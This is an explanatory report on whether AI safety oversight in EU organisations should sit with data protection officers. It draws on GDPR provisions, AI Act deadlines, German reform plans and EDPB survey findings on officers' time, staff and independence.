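# Whether AI safety oversight inside firms should sit with data protection officers

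## What data protection officers do and what AI safety oversight would ask of them

An organisation appoints a data protection officer (DPO) to advise it on how it handles personal data and to check that it follows data protection law. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a payroll record or a hospital scan. Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, set out the role. A DPO may be an employee or a contractor, but the law forbids the organisation to tell the DPO how to do the job.

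Firms that need someone to oversee their use of artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to the data protection officer (DPO) or the privacy team, because the DPO's post already exists and has some independence. But a DPO's legal task concerns personal data, and much of what can go wrong with an AI model does not involve personal data.

### The post under the GDPR

Data protection officers (DPOs) predate the GDPR. A 2001 regulation already required EU institutions to appoint them, and some member states had national versions of the post. The GDPR made it a general requirement with common rules, and it spread quickly. The *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national data protection regulators, cites 2023 research that put the number of organisations with a registered DPO at more than 700,000.

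Article 37 of the GDPR requires three kinds of organisation to appoint a data protection officer (DPO): public authorities and bodies, except courts acting as courts; organisations whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, such as online advertising networks; and organisations whose core activities consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions. The duty applies to controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and to processors, which handle data for them, regardless of staff numbers or turnover. Other organisations may appoint a DPO voluntarily. Several organisations may share a DPO, and the DPO may work part-time or hold another job alongside the role.

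Article 39 of the GDPR requires the data protection officer (DPO) to inform and advise the organisation and its staff about their duties, monitor compliance, including through training and audits, and cooperate with the supervisory authority, the public regulator that enforces data protection law. The DPO also advises on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which a controller must complete in writing before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller, not the DPO, makes the decisions about processing. It may reject the DPO's advice and is legally responsible either way.

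Article 38 sets out the guarantees. The organisation must involve the DPO properly and in good time in all data protection issues, and must supply the resources and access that the DPO's tasks require. It may not give the DPO instructions about those tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management, and members of the public can contact the DPO about their own data. The DPO may have other duties if they create no conflict of interests. However, regulators who examined the post in 2023 found that some officers had too few resources and some received instructions.

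### Do the current reforms change who must have one?

At EU level they do not, at least so far. Two reform packages share the name "Digital Omnibus". The one on AI became law in July 2026 and does not change the GDPR's text. The other would amend the GDPR but is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

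*The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, describes a limited set of GDPR amendments on matters such as data reuse, access requests, breach notification and automated decisions, but none on the appointment of DPOs. The package could still have affected appointments indirectly, because a narrower definition of personal data would reduce the processing that counts towards the Article 37 thresholds. The definition heads the list of proposed changes in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), but the Council wants to keep the present one, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

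Section 38 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act goes well beyond Article 37. A private firm must appoint a DPO once 20 people there are constantly engaged in automated processing of personal data. Whatever its size, it must also appoint one if its processing requires a DPIA, or if it processes data commercially to pass it on or for market and opinion research. In the *Foederale Modernisierungsagenda*, a December 2025 modernisation programme of the federal and state governments, the federal government undertook to introduce a repeal of this national duty by the end of 2026.

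The repeal is now in a draft interior ministry bill on administrative procedure dated 27 November 2026, according to De lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German data protection blog. Only the Article 37 duty would remain from 1 January 2028. Parliament has yet to vote on the bill.

For AI, the clause about DPIAs matters more than the headcount threshold of 20. A recruitment agency with a dozen staff that scores applicants with an AI tool may well need a DPIA, and in Germany that alone currently requires it to have a DPO. Under the draft, the agency would still owe the DPIA but might have no officer to advise on it. The German association of DPOs, BvD, made the general point a year earlier in *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025), arguing that the duties remain and fall to management alone, which then has to pay for legal advice. The association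 is defending its members' jobs, but de lege data agrees that the draft removes a function and no substantive duties. The draft would also limit the special protection from dismissal for in-house DPOs in Germany to those whose appointment is mandatory under EU law. A firm that kept its DPO voluntarily and added AI duties would give them to someone with weaker job protection than today, although Articles 37 to 39 apply in full to voluntary appointments.

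### Model risk, in a hospital and at a developer

Model risk is the risk of harm from an AI model's capabilities or behaviour, whether or not personal data is involved. AI safety oversight means checking that the organisation finds and reduces this risk, and that only people with the authority to accept the remaining risk do so. Whoever does the checking must be independent of the teams that build or use AI.

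Suppose a hospital buys a tool to flag suspected tumours on chest scans. The vendor tested it on images from a different make of scanner, and on the hospital's images it misses more tumours than the vendor's figures suggest. Patients will come to harm even if the hospital has a lawful basis for processing every scan, stores the files securely and answers every access request on time. AI safety oversight would require someone outside the radiology department to insist on a trial with the hospital's own scans and to track the rate of missed tumours after each software update. The medical director, not the purchasing office, would decide whether the remaining error rate is tolerable.

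Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, finds in testing that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The test network is artificial and holds nobody's data. The overseer would have to judge whether the tests were thorough enough to show what the model can do, and whether the safeguards hold against users who try to get round them. The overseer would also have to make sure that whoever makes the release decision (the decision to put the model into use inside or outside the company) has the authority to make it and has seen the evidence.

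A DPO's habit of considering harm to people first is useful in such work. *AI Officer and DPO* (2026), an essay by Vladan Rámiš and František Nonnemann of the Czech data protection association, published by the European Federation of Data Protection Officers (EFDPO), points out that conventional risk management measures severity by the damage to the organisation, whereas the GDPR and the EU's AI Act measure it mainly by the harm to the people affected. A DPO trained to think about patients before the hospital's finances has a head start with the tumour tool. The advantage is smaller at the developer, because the victims of an AI-run break-in may not be customers or appear in any of the company's records, and the case calls for skill in judging an attack test.

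### Three lines of defence

Large firms, especially banks, commonly divide risk work into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second sets standards for them, advises them and checks what they do. The third, usually internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their work and reports to the board. In the hospital, the radiologists who use the tumour tool are the first line, a clinical risk or compliance function is the second, and the auditors are the third.

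Rámiš and Nonnemann call the DPO a classic example of the second line. This fits because a DPO advises and monitors but does not decide how to process data. But the post is unusual for that line because a DPO takes no instructions on data protection tasks, while a compliance manager normally takes instructions from an executive. The audits in Article 39 also overlap with work that many firms leave to the third line.

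AI safety oversight, as defined above, also belongs in the second line, which is part of the attraction of giving it to the DPO. But according to the essay, firms use the title "AI Officer" for two incompatible jobs. One is to promote AI by coordinating its deployment, helping departments adopt it and leading the rollout. The other is to oversee its use, which is the job of an AI governance officer. A DPO who promotes AI has moved into the first line and can no longer check the result independently. Similarly, researchers at a developer who design a model's safeguards are doing first-line work, even if their department has "safety" in its name, and someone else has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

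### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, assigns duties by the type of system and the firm's role in the supply chain. It covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* sets out. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market. A deployer, such as the hospital, uses a system under its own authority without having built it.

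The Act bans a short list of practices. Most of its detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or work inside medical devices. Providers of these systems must run a risk management process under Article 9, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and assign competent people to oversee it. Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and synthetic media. Companies that supply general-purpose models have separate duties, which for the most capable models include testing, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

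This structure creates no officer equivalent to the DPO. Comparing the two roles, Rámiš and Nonnemann describe the AI governance officer as an internal function that firms derive from their other obligations, with no statutory backing for its independence. The closest role in the Act is the person who exercises human oversight of a particular system in operation under Article 26. The Act gives that person no direct reporting line to top management and no protection from dismissal.

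The essay overstates the DPO's place in the Act when it cites Article 27(5) as obliging deployers to involve the DPO in a fundamental rights impact assessment. In the Act as adopted in 2024, that paragraph requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to draw up a questionnaire template, and it does not mention DPOs. The DPO's connection to the rights assessment is less direct. Under Article 27(4), the assessment complements any DPIA that already covers some of the same obligations, and the GDPR obliges controllers to seek the DPO's advice on a DPIA.

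The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI half of the omnibus reforms, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory structures were late and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, give the new dates. The regulation did not postpone the bans already in force or the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* stresses.

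| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on suppliers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
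| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems embedded in products |

Medical devices are among the products in the last row, as the National Law Review notes. A tumour-detection tool regulated as a medical device would therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties until August 2028, although the GDPR and medical device law apply to it in the meantime. The frontier developer has had duties since August 2025, and the amendment gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

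Two smaller changes affect the case for using the DPO. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to take measures that support this understanding, so an AI training programme has a weaker legal basis. The other change strengthens the case by letting more firms, including deployers, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. When a firm does this, that part of its AI testing becomes a data protection matter, and the DPO must be involved.

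### Three proposals that are easy to confuse

"Give AI oversight to data protection" can mean at least three things. The most literal is that the DPO personally becomes the AI governance officer, which Rámiš and Nonnemann recommend for many organisations. Their main reasons are practical. Most companies and public bodies cannot spare a full-time employee for AI governance, the work may not fill a full-time post, and the DPO already knows the organisation's processes and data flows. They find no statute that forbids combining the roles, provided this creates no conflict of interests, but they accept that the roles should be separate where the DPO lacks the capacity for both. Their federation represents DPOs and so has an interest in the answer, and their essay covers compliance in organisations that use AI, not the testing of frontier models.

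A looser arrangement gives the work to the wider privacy team. A privacy lawyer or engineer runs the inventory of AI systems and the assessments, while the DPO advises on personal data as before. Many privacy professionals already do this kind of AI work, but that is weak evidence that the DPO should take on the role personally, because the guarantees of Article 38 cover only the DPO and not the rest of the team. A team member who objects to a deployment has only the protection of ordinary employment law.

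The remaining proposal is to create a separate AI role with the same guarantees as the DPO. Either a legislator or a company, through its own statutes and contracts, would ensure that the holder takes no instructions on how to do the job, cannot be dismissed for doing it, and has direct access to top management. Someone who thinks the GDPR protects DPOs' independence very well could still conclude that DPOs are the wrong people to judge an AI model, so praise for the design of the post supports this proposal at least as well as it supports giving DPOs more work.

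### Six tests

The articles that define the DPO also offer a way to examine each proposal, because they divide the role into parts that can succeed or fail separately.

The first question is whether AI safety falls within the DPO's remit, because the role's resources and independence depend on it. The GDPR entitles the DPO to be involved in issues about personal data, so the remit fits only if the model risks that matter in a given organisation involve personal data. Article 38 obliges the organisation to provide the time, staff and money that the data protection tasks need, but its wording does not cover the extra work that AI duties would bring. The GDPR also bans the organisation from instructing the DPO on the tasks in Article 39, but it is uncertain how far that protection extends to work the GDPR does not mention.

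An overseer has a conflict of interest when checking decisions that he or she made or helped to make. Article 38(6) forbids this for a DPO, and the mixed uses of the title "AI Officer" make such conflicts likely. Article 37 requires a DPO to have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. For AI safety oversight, the hospital needs someone who can assess a clinical validation study, and the developer needs someone who can tell a rigorous capability test from a weak one.

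A DPO can inspect processing, advise against it, take objections to top management and deal directly with the regulator, but cannot stop it. Advice may be enough when a hospital is using a tool it can switch off the next day. Advice is harder to rely on when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, because the developer cannot recall those copies.

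## What surveys and inspections found about officers' time, staff and standing

Before an organisation adds AI oversight to the DPO's post, it needs to know whether the officer has enough time, staff and influence for the existing job. The best evidence comes from 2023, when 25 data protection authorities across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) jointly investigated the post. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published the combined results in January 2024. Most respondents said that the officer has the means to do the job and that the organisation follows the officer's advice. But in the typical country more than half of the officers hold the post part-time, and officers gave more negative answers than employers did.

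### How the authorities collected the answers

The authorities approached 42,875 organisations and 19,087 DPOs. They received completed questionnaires from 15,108 of the organisations, just over a third, but from only 2,382 of the DPOs, or one in eight. Organisations therefore supplied 86% of the responses about how they treat their DPOs. The EDPB acknowledges that organisations may have described their compliance more favourably than their DPOs would have.

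Its report gives some answers separately for the two groups, as means of the national results:

| Answer | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO is consulted on data protection issues all the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Employers gave more positive answers than officers, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect differences between countries rather than employers flattering themselves, because most authorities wrote to only one of the two groups.

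Answers about compliance were more favourable in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys. Authorities in Austria, Bavaria, France, Greece, Latvia and Sweden formally investigated a small number of organisations, while others, including those in Belgium, Portugal and Spain, sent out questionnaires in bulk. Respondents under investigation have a reason to say they comply. The investigated organisations may also have been better than average at complying. The Austrian authority, for example, examined eleven banks. It notes in the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF DPO* (2024), a companion volume to the main report, that the banks, not their DPOs, gave all the answers.

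The EDPB's averages give each authority equal weight, although one processed 10 replies and another 10,257, well over half of the total. The EDPB worked out a percentage for each authority, then took either the mean or the median of those percentages. A median of 46% is therefore the figure for the middle-ranked authority's respondents, not for all of Europe's DPOs. The common questionnaire had no questions about an organisation's size, the kind of processing it does or the kind of data it holds, so nobody can separate the results for hospitals or technology companies.

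### Time, staff and money

The median share of DPOs who work full-time in the post was 45.82%, and national results ranged from about 8% to 83%. The median share who serve several organisations was 33.97%. The GDPR allows DPOs to work part-time and to serve several organisations, and a small wholesaler may not process enough personal data to keep a full-time officer busy. The authorities were more concerned about in-house officers whose other work leaves too little time for DPO tasks, and about external officers with too many clients. A mean of 13% of organisations and 17% of DPOs said that a tenth or less of a full-time employee's working hours could go to DPO tasks.

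Some authorities were also concerned that many officers have no deputy. Without one, the work stops when the officer falls ill, goes on holiday or resigns.

Even so, most respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient in 19 of the 23 national results that the EDPB charts, although the share ranged from 38% to 100%. It averaged 91% across the four authorities that questioned only private organisations and 66% across the six that questioned public bodies. Public-sector DPOs were also less likely to have a deputy (36.4% against 56.3%) or a budget (26.6% against 56.8%).

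Those two groups of authorities cover different countries, so the gap might be between countries rather than sectors. But Belgium's authority questioned both sectors, and it reports in the EDPB's national volume that 61.3% of public-sector respondents found the resources insufficient, against 33.3% in the private sector. A public hospital that wants its DPO to oversee a tumour-detection tool is therefore in the sector where officers most often lack a deputy or a budget.

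Among DPOs who have a budget, a median of 47.04% manage it themselves. One authority pointed out that those who do not may hesitate to criticise the organisation for fear that management will cut their budget.

The EDPB's findings on experience were better. About half of the DPOs had done the job for at least six years, and a median of 90.91% of respondents said that the officer or the officer's staff had experience or expert knowledge of data protection. Training was less consistent. The most common answer was more than 32 hours a year, but a median of only 24.7% received that much, and a median of 4.3% received none. The board was concerned that the AI Act and four other new EU digital laws could take up more training time than many DPOs get, even for officers with no AI duties beyond personal data.

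### The EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions and agencies, published raw counts for its part of the exercise, so its results are not averaged across countries. Its *Results of the Survey on the designation and position* (2024) covers 69 responses from 71 institutions. Only 19 of the 69 DPOs worked full-time in the role, 32 had a deputy and 19 had a budget. Twenty-one had no staff to help them, and another 27 had help equal to less than one full-time person. Thirty-nine considered their resources sufficient.

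These bodies have had DPOs for more than twenty years, and 52 of the 69 officers had at least six years' experience of applying data protection rules, so the newness of the role cannot explain the shortage of staff. The work is not light either, since 45 of the officers received more than ten internal requests for advice a month.

In *Berufsverband der Datenschutzbeauftragten Deutschlands (BvD) Autumn Conference*, a speech to German DPOs, the head of the EDPS, Wiewiórowski (2024), began his list of common challenges with the lack of resources. He also described a proposal that each EU institution appoint an "AI Act Correspondent", a role distinct from the DPO's. His stated reason was to prevent data protection from dissolving into a general concern with AI, not to reduce workload. He still expected DPOs to join any discussion of AI systems that process personal data.

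### Access to decisions and to the top

Officers need to be consulted as well as given enough time. A median of 22.54% of respondents to the joint survey said that the DPO was involved in data protection issues all the time, and a median of 28.00% said 75% to 99% of the time. The EDPB did not define involvement, so respondents may have counted different things. A median of 41.92% said the DPO always had enough information, and 44.17% said the DPO did most of the time.

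Most organisations also say they follow their DPO's advice. A median of 53.86% said they followed the DPO's opinions "very well" and 36.43% chose "good", while hardly any chose "poorly". But a median of only 34.59% said they always document their reasons when they reject the advice. An internal auditor trying to find out why a hospital started using an AI tool against the DPO's advice would therefore often find no recorded explanation.

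Surveys with different respondents give a similar or slightly worse picture. In the *DPO Survey 2024 Results Report* from CEDPO, a confederation of DPO associations, 89% of officers said that internal rules required their organisation to consult them, but only 15% said it always did so. Thirty-nine per cent said it rarely or never documented its reasons for not following their advice. In *The evolving role of data protection officers*, from the consultancy KPMG, 24% of DPOs take part in new technology projects from the beginning, while more than 40% become involved only once deployment has started. KPMG sells services in this field, but if the figure is even roughly right, it matters for AI, because an officer who arrives after a hospital has bought an AI tumour tool can ask for monitoring but can no longer demand a trial on the hospital's own scans before the contract.

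DPOs do not all perform the same tasks. A mean of 85.2% of respondents said that the DPO advises on DPIAs. A median of 69.66% said that the DPO monitors how the organisation carries them out, and the figure in the lowest country was 31.38%. The EDPB could not tell whether organisations had withheld the monitoring task or had never needed it.

Other organisations involve the DPO too much. A median of 32.88% of respondents said that the DPO drafts or carries out DPIAs, although that is the controller's job and the DPO is supposed to check the result. A mean of about half said that the DPO handles people's requests about their own data, and a median of 17% that the DPO takes part in decisions on processing. Similarly, a DPO who begins by commenting on AI assessments could easily end up writing them, particularly if nobody else in the organisation knows how.

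The GDPR does not say how often the DPO must report to top management. The most common answer was once or twice a year, with a median of 45.64%. On average, 14.8% of respondents expected more than four reports a year and 16.9% expected none. In four countries, at least 30% expected none. A yearly report may be enough for a stable set of customer records, but it suits an AI tool less well if the vendor updates the model every few months.

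A median of 13.82% of respondents said that the DPO receives instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids, and in eight countries the share was above 20%. Dismissal or punishment for doing the job was rare, ranging from 0% to 4.35% by country. The EU institutions' result, three officers out of 69, equals the top of that range. The true rate could be higher, because employers gave most of the answers and dismissed officers were no longer there to respond.

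### How the authorities judged the results

Ten authorities had a broadly positive impression of what they found (Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Malta, Spain and the EDPS). Four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient (Croatia, Czechia, Finland and Greece). Portugal's authority found reasonable awareness but a significant deficit in compliance. The Dutch authority found awareness far above average, which it attributed to having invited only registered DPOs to answer.

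The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) called the results "encouraging" in the press release for its report, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). It said that most data protection officers (DPOs) have the skills they need, train regularly, have clearly defined tasks and receive no instructions on how to do them, and that most consider that they have the means to do their job. A practitioner in *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, also sees a "trend toward maturity" in how companies treat the role.

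Yet up to 15 of the authorities also reported that some DPOs probably had conflicts of interest or faced risks to their independence. The typical DPO is in a decent position, but a substantial minority are not. This is a problem for AI oversight because that minority is likely to be in the organisations where Rámiš and Nonnemann's case for combining the roles is strongest, those that cannot spare an employee for AI governance. Such organisations probably also have a part-time DPO and no deputy. The authorities did not ask about size, so their data cannot confirm this, but it would be surprising if this were wrong.

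### Luxembourg's inspections

In 2018, soon after the GDPR began to apply, Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, began auditing the DPO's role rather than relying on questionnaires. DataGuidance, a legal news service, counts 25 audits, mostly in the private sector, while Ecovis' *Luxembourg DPA imposed fines for the violations* counts 28. The CNPD's checklist for organisations, which JD Supra reproduces, covers mostly the same topics as the later European survey, including expertise, resources, autonomy and involvement in data protection matters.

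The CNPD published a first batch of 18 decisions in June 2021. Not all of them found failures in DPO arrangements. According to the EDPB's *Luxembourg’s supervisory authority CNPD has published 18 decisions* (2021), the batch also included cases on video surveillance and location tracking, and the CNPD closed some cases without finding an infringement.

The fines were small. DataGuidance reports that in October 2021 the CNPD fined one company €15,400 for breaking the rules on the DPO's involvement, independence, advice and monitoring, and ordered it to correct the breaches. Ecovis reports two more fines, of €13,200 and €18,000. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million for such breaches, or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher.

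Conformally, a database of enforcement cases, summarises a €13,200 decision against a company that had not given its DPO the necessary resources or involved the DPO in all data protection matters. The company also had no control plan to show that the DPO was monitoring compliance properly. A questionnaire is unlikely to reveal such a gap, because an employer can sincerely answer that the DPO monitors compliance without having seen a plan for it. Firms that give a DPO responsibility for AI could apply the CNPD's test by asking for a schedule showing which AI systems the officer will check this year and how. But a few dozen audits in one small country, opened when the post was new to most firms, are not enough to estimate a failure rate for Europe today.

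### Privacy teams since 2023

Conditions may have worsened since the joint survey, at least for the teams around the DPO. ISACA, an international IT audit, security and governance association, surveys privacy professionals every year and polled more than 1,800 of them in September 2025 (IDM, *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard*). The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier (ISACA, 2026) and nine the year before that (ISACA, *63 percent of privacy professionals find their jobs more stressful now*).

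The sharp fall in median team size appears in the worldwide figures but not in the European edition (ISACA, 2026), where the median team had five people in both years. The worldwide fall may partly reflect who answered, since ISACA polls its own community and does not appear to survey the same organisations each year.

European respondents were about as pessimistic about budgets as respondents worldwide. Worldwide, 43% called their privacy budget underfunded and half expected it to shrink within a year. In Europe the shares were 44% and 54%, according to ISACA's *Privacy budgets expected to shrink despite rising risks*. Quinn, in *1 in 4 Privacy Pros Expecting a Major Breach in 2026*, puts the European sample at almost 500 people. These are opinions and forecasts from people who would benefit from larger budgets, not figures from company accounts.

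The difference between legal and technical staffing bears more directly on AI. In Europe, 39% of respondents said that legal and compliance roles in privacy were understaffed, while 51% said so of technical roles. Worldwide, technical expertise was the skill respondents most often found lacking. A firm that gives AI work to its privacy team, without making the DPO personally responsible, avoids overloading one officer. But it still needs the team's scarcest people, its technical staff, to read test results and question engineers. Board support does not solve this. ISACA found that 56% of respondents thought their board gave privacy adequate priority, but only 22% expected a larger budget.

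### What a one-tenth post leaves

A DPO role that takes up a small percentage of an employee's time can amount to very few days a year. The EDPS's *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) gives the example of a full-time employee who works 200 days a year and spends 10% of them, or 20 days, on the DPO's duties. DPOs of EU institutions meet twice a year, and each meeting can take four days, including two for travel. That can leave about 12 days for everything else: advice, DPIAs, monitoring, staff training, data breaches and requests from the public.

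Now add one review of an AI tool, such as the hospital's tumour detector, and suppose it takes three days. The officer spends the first reading the vendor's validation study, the second going through the local trial with radiologists and the IT department, and the third writing the advice and answering objections. Three days is an assumption, and probably a low one for someone new to clinical statistics. The cost depends on the size of the post:

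| Share of a full-time job | Days a year | Days left after the two meetings | Share of those taken by one three-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 12 | 25% |
| 20% | 40 | 32 | 9% |
| 50% | 100 | 92 | 3% |
| 100% | 200 | 192 | 2% |

In the one-tenth post, a single review takes a quarter of the remaining time, and four would take all of it. If the hospital's vendor issues four software updates a year and each needs half a day of checking, the same tool takes five days instead of three. A hospital with ten AI tools would need 30 days for the first reviews alone. An officer at 10% could not do them, an officer at 20% would have two days left for data protection, and a full-time officer could manage.

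Most DPOs do not travel to meetings of EU institutions, so an officer in a private firm might keep some of those eight days, though training would use up part of them. One-tenth posts do exist. Of the 51 officers in the EDPS survey who stated what share of their hours they could give to the role, five said 10% or less and another eight said between 11% and 20%.

The arithmetic is a reason not to add AI work to a post without adding time, but the roles could still be combined if the time grows with the work. The EDPS advises institutions to set a percentage of working time for a part-time DPO, encourage the officer to draw up a work plan and review the allocation periodically. It also strongly recommends that they consider a full-time officer, at least when the function is new. An organisation could likewise give AI work its own percentage and review both shares whenever it buys another tool.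 Some AI work will reach the DPO in any case, because the EDPS expects officers to understand and advise on every AI system that processes personal data.

### Do DPOs prevent harm?

The authorities asked about the DPO's working conditions, such as whether the DPO has a deputy, sees the right papers and reports to top management. They did not measure whether organisations with well-resourced DPOs suffer fewer breaches or treat people better, so the surveys cannot establish how much protection an extra day of the officer's time provides.

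The opinions of people in the field are a poor guide to whether DPOs improve compliance. In January 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, published a survey of more than a thousand data protection professionals. About three quarters expected that a regulator who inspected an average company would find relevant violations. This is discouraging, since many such companies have had a DPO for years, but respondents were judging companies in general, and the same companies might be worse without a DPO. Self-selection is another problem with this kind of survey. *Evidence Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026), noyb's later study of GDPR paperwork, recruited respondents through the group's social media accounts and weekly newsletter, which reach people who already follow a privacy campaign.

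ISACA reports that 61% of respondents with little or no confidence in their organisation's ability to keep sensitive data private expected a budget cut, compared with half of all respondents. Both answers are opinions from the same people, and someone who is pessimistic about their employer may well be pessimistic about the budget too.

A proper test would be difficult. Organisations with risky processing are more likely to appoint a strong DPO, but more can also go wrong in them, so a simple comparison could make DPOs look harmful. A good officer may also raise the number of recorded breaches by uncovering and reporting ones that would otherwise stay hidden.

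Respondents who call the DPO's resources sufficient mean sufficient for data protection, not that the DPO has time to spare. Even the favourable figures are therefore weak support for adding AI duties. But an overstretched DPO who spends three days on the tumour tool may still catch a problem that nobody else in the hospital would have looked for. Whether that is worth three fewer days on data protection depends on what the DPO would otherwise have done with them, and on whether the hospital would have found someone else for the AI work.

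Germany may soon provide better evidence about data protection itself. If its parliament repeals the national duty to appoint a DPO from 2028, researchers could compare outcomes before and after the change, either between firms that drop their officer and similar firms that keep one, or between firms just above and just below the old threshold of 20 people. Complaints, regulators' findings and the quality of DPIAs would be better measures than reported breaches alone. None of these would measure AI safety failures, such as tumours missed by a badly tested AI tool.

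## Which AI risks fall within a data protection officer's remit

The GDPR gives a DPO grounds to see an AI project only if the project involves personal data. Most AI projects do at some stage, so the remit is wide. It covers a chatbot that repeats a private phone number, a recruitment tool that marks down older applicants and even, on a fair reading, a hospital tool that misses tumours. But the GDPR does not oblige a developer to tell its DPO that a new model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, abilities that are just as dangerous if the model has never processed personal data.

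### How a matter reaches the officer

"Processing" covers almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting and erasing it. If an AI project includes any of this, Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the DPO, even if the risk is low. EU institutions follow the same rule under a parallel regulation, and the EDPS advises them to consult the DPO while planning an IT project.

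One reason to start that early is to find out whether the project will process personal data at all, so a DPO has to look at some projects that turn out to be outside the remit. The EDPS suggests a "DPO consultation" checkbox on project forms, and an institution may write internal rules requiring staff to consult the DPO in other situations.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Three kinds of processing always qualify: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data or data on criminal convictions, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of further cases. The controller must seek the data protection officer's advice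 on the DPIA. If a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before going ahead.

The hospital's tumour detector uses scans, which are personal data, so the data protection officer should hear of the tool before the hospital signs a contract. Because scans are also health data and the hospital processes them in large numbers, it needs to carry out a data protection impact assessment. If the assessment shows that patients would still face a high risk with every safeguard in place, the hospital has to consult the regulator.

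### What a DPIA must contain

Article 35(7) sets a minimum of four items:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest that the controller relies on;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, meaning the people whose data the controller processes;
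- the measures that the controller plans to take against those risks and to show that it complies with the GDPR.

For the tumour detector, the description would follow a scan from the hospital's machine to the vendor's software and back. Under the second item, the hospital would explain why the software needs a patient's date of birth, if it does. The third would cover leaks, unauthorised access and what happens to a patient when the software is wrong. The fourth might include encryption, a radiologist's second reading and a limit on how long the vendor keeps each image. The hospital must review the DPIA when the risk changes, and a software update can easily change it.

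### The case for a wide remit

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can involve personal data during both training and use. Developers usually train them on text scraped from the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted for public consultation in July, describe scraping as large-scale processing that often happens without people's knowledge. The sources include social media, discussion forums and personal blogs, so it is hard to scrape at scale without collecting personal data. Later, users type personal data into prompts or ask the model about other people.

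The model itself is a harder case than its training or use because its weights are numbers, not readable records. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must carry an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from it, or obtain such data through queries. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, which sets a high bar (Mondaq, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*).

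Developers who claim that a model is anonymous need to test that claim and document the results. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises them to set up a procedure for evaluating and documenting the risk of identification. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* says they can put the evidence in a DPIA or keep it separately, and warns that national regulators do not always agree on what makes data anonymous.

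The opinion leaves regulators to decide case by case whether a language model contains personal data. Even if a developer proves that its model is anonymous, the DPO still has a role, because the developer scraped the web to train the model and will receive users' prompts. But a model that predicts the strength of steel alloys from laboratory measurements may fall entirely outside the DPO's remit.

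How wide the remit is also depends on which harms count. Article 35 of the GDPR refers to people's "rights and freedoms". EU regulators said in their 2017 guidelines on DPIAs that this phrase mainly concerns privacy and data protection but can extend to other fundamental rights, such as free speech and freedom from discrimination. Recital 75, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, also lists physical damage as a possible result of processing personal data.

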